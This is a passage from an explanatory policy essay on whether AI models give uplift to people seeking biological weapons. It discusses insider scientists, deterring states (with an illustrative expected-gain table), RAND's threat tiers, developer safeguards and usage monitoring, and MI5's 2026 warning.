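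The scientists in Anthropic's cases resemble insiders in some ways. The scientist in the second case probably worked with a group that had the virus in its laboratory, and the application in the third case described access to high-security facilities. But Anthropic was mainly concerned about what their institutions might do with the research. "Insider" usually means someone who acts against their employer's wishes, and none of the five cases involved that.

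Some specialists considered insiders a leading threat even before modern chatbots. In 2022, Audrey Kurth Cronin argued in CTC Sentinel, a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, that the most significant new biological risks came largely from "knowledgeable scientists with questionable motives", groups backed by hostile states, and people experimenting irresponsibly with new biotechnology. This is an expert judgement, without an estimate of how many such scientists there are or how much a model would help them.

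The public evidence on insiders acting alone is very thin. The anthrax letters predate language models by two decades, and Anthropic's report contains no evidence on them. A developer would also struggle to recognise such an insider in its records, because their conversations might look the same as those of a colleague doing the same job for good reasons.

An employer is better placed to notice a problem, because it knows which project each scientist is assigned to. It could log how staff use a model and look into requests unrelated to their work. But scientists often read outside their own projects, so most of these alerts would be false. Controls on the dangerous material itself don't require guessing what someone intends, and they would also protect against an insider who never used AI.

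### Deterring states and raising their costs

A government that wants a biological weapon can hire specialists, build laboratories and use whichever model it can get. Many analysts therefore think other countries have to deter it by persuading it that a weapon isn't worth having. A RAND report from August 2026 takes this view, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). The RAND analysts sorted possible attackers into six types, from a poorly resourced individual to a state with AI and life-science research close to America's. They concluded that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly can't stop a state, which is easier to deter. Ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

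The analysts considered only attacks at least ten times as severe as COVID-19. A government might be easy to deter from an attack that severe, which could kill its own people, but harder to deter from a smaller attack that it could deny. Their conclusion may therefore not hold for assassination weapons like those South Africa made.

The idea that states need persuading not to pursue biological weapons predates concern about AI. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has published a collection of essays on how to remove governments' incentives to develop or use these weapons. The main treaty against them, the Biological Weapons Convention, bans countries from making, stockpiling or using them. A United Nations working group on strengthening the convention is due to meet in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change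 Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

One reply is that developers should still make a state's work slower and more expensive, even if they can't stop it. This can help deter a government, because a programme is less attractive when it is less likely to succeed. Suppose a government values a successful weapon at 100 points and loses 20 by trying to make one. It also faces a 30 per cent chance that other countries will catch it and impose a 60-point penalty, which lowers its expected gain by 18 points.

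| What the programme can use | Chance of success | Expected gain without a penalty | Expected gain with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 30% | 10 | −8 |
| AI with effective restrictions | 35% | 15 | −3 |
| AI without restrictions | 45% | 25 | 7 |

With these invented numbers, restrictions alone don't deter the government, because it still expects to gain 15 points. The penalty alone works until the government gets unrestricted AI. Restrictions and the penalty together keep the expected gain below zero. Real governments don't calculate this neatly, and some want a weapon mainly to frighten their neighbours, but the example shows why deterrence isn't a reason to give up on safeguards.

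Anthropic's second case offers some support for this reply. The safeguards didn't stop the researcher from using Claude, but they limited the work to weak models, and Anthropic estimates that a stronger one would have helped substantially more. The first case is less encouraging, since the operator lost only a few days to the ban. How much the research slowed in either case is unknown, and a state that can use another developer's model may lose very little.

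Deterrence is also limited, because other countries have to find the programme and be confident about what it is. Koblentz's caution about the five cases shows how difficult that can be, even with access to scientists' own words. The RAND analysts recommend combining warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies, because each may see only a harmless-looking part of a larger pattern. Anthropic argues that AI companies can see things that governments cannot, since researchers sometimes reveal secrets while asking for help. It shared its findings from the first case with government authorities.

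This makes usage records more valuable as intelligence than as a measure of uplift. It also creates a dilemma for developers. A company that bans every suspicious scientist makes their work a little harder but can no longer see what they are doing, while one that lets them continue so that investigators can watch may be helping a weapons programme. The right choice probably depends on how capable the model is. Letting someone use a weak model for paperwork does little harm, but access to a model that could replace a missing specialist might do serious damage before anyone understood the project.

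International cooperation matters for both approaches. The RAND analysts proposed nine overlapping defences, several of which would be weaker if the United States acted alone. ScholarPeer reports that the most difficult would take more than four years to build. Models are likely to improve a great deal in that time.

### MI5's warning

Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, said in its annual threat speech on 13 October 2026 that AI could help people make destructive biological weapons but had not yet done so, according to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). He also warned that less sophisticated attackers could gain "a capability uplift" from AI unless governments put effective guardrails in place.

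MI5 chief McCallum's greatest worry about the misuse of AI was that terrorists would develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, Reuters reported in *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). MI5 has already caught potential attackers trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, which is evidence of real use, but for more ordinary kinds of violence.

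The warning has the same focus as the developers' main thresholds, even though MI5 puts about as much effort into hostile states as into terrorism. CNN reports that MI5's caseload of state threats has quadrupled in a decade and that it now devotes more resources to them than it did during the Cold War. But MI5 mainly deals with threats inside Britain, where a terrorist is more likely than a foreign government to be making a weapon, so the warning's focus doesn't show that MI5 thinks states would gain little from AI.

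Bettelheim and Owens describe a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 per cent of whom thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. They saw the main threat as lower barriers for less skilled actors and states. A government starting its first programme may have money and laboratories but few people with relevant experience, so AI advice could help such a government more than it would have helped the Soviet Union.

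Like McCallum's warning, the survey is a judgement about risk, not a measurement of uplift. But MI5 may be able to supply some of the information missing from Anthropic's records. Its new AI Threat Assessment Centre combines security and technical expertise from MI5, AISI and other agencies, according to EconoTimes. If developers share suspicious cases with the centre, its staff could compare them with secret intelligence about who funds a laboratory and what its government wants from it.
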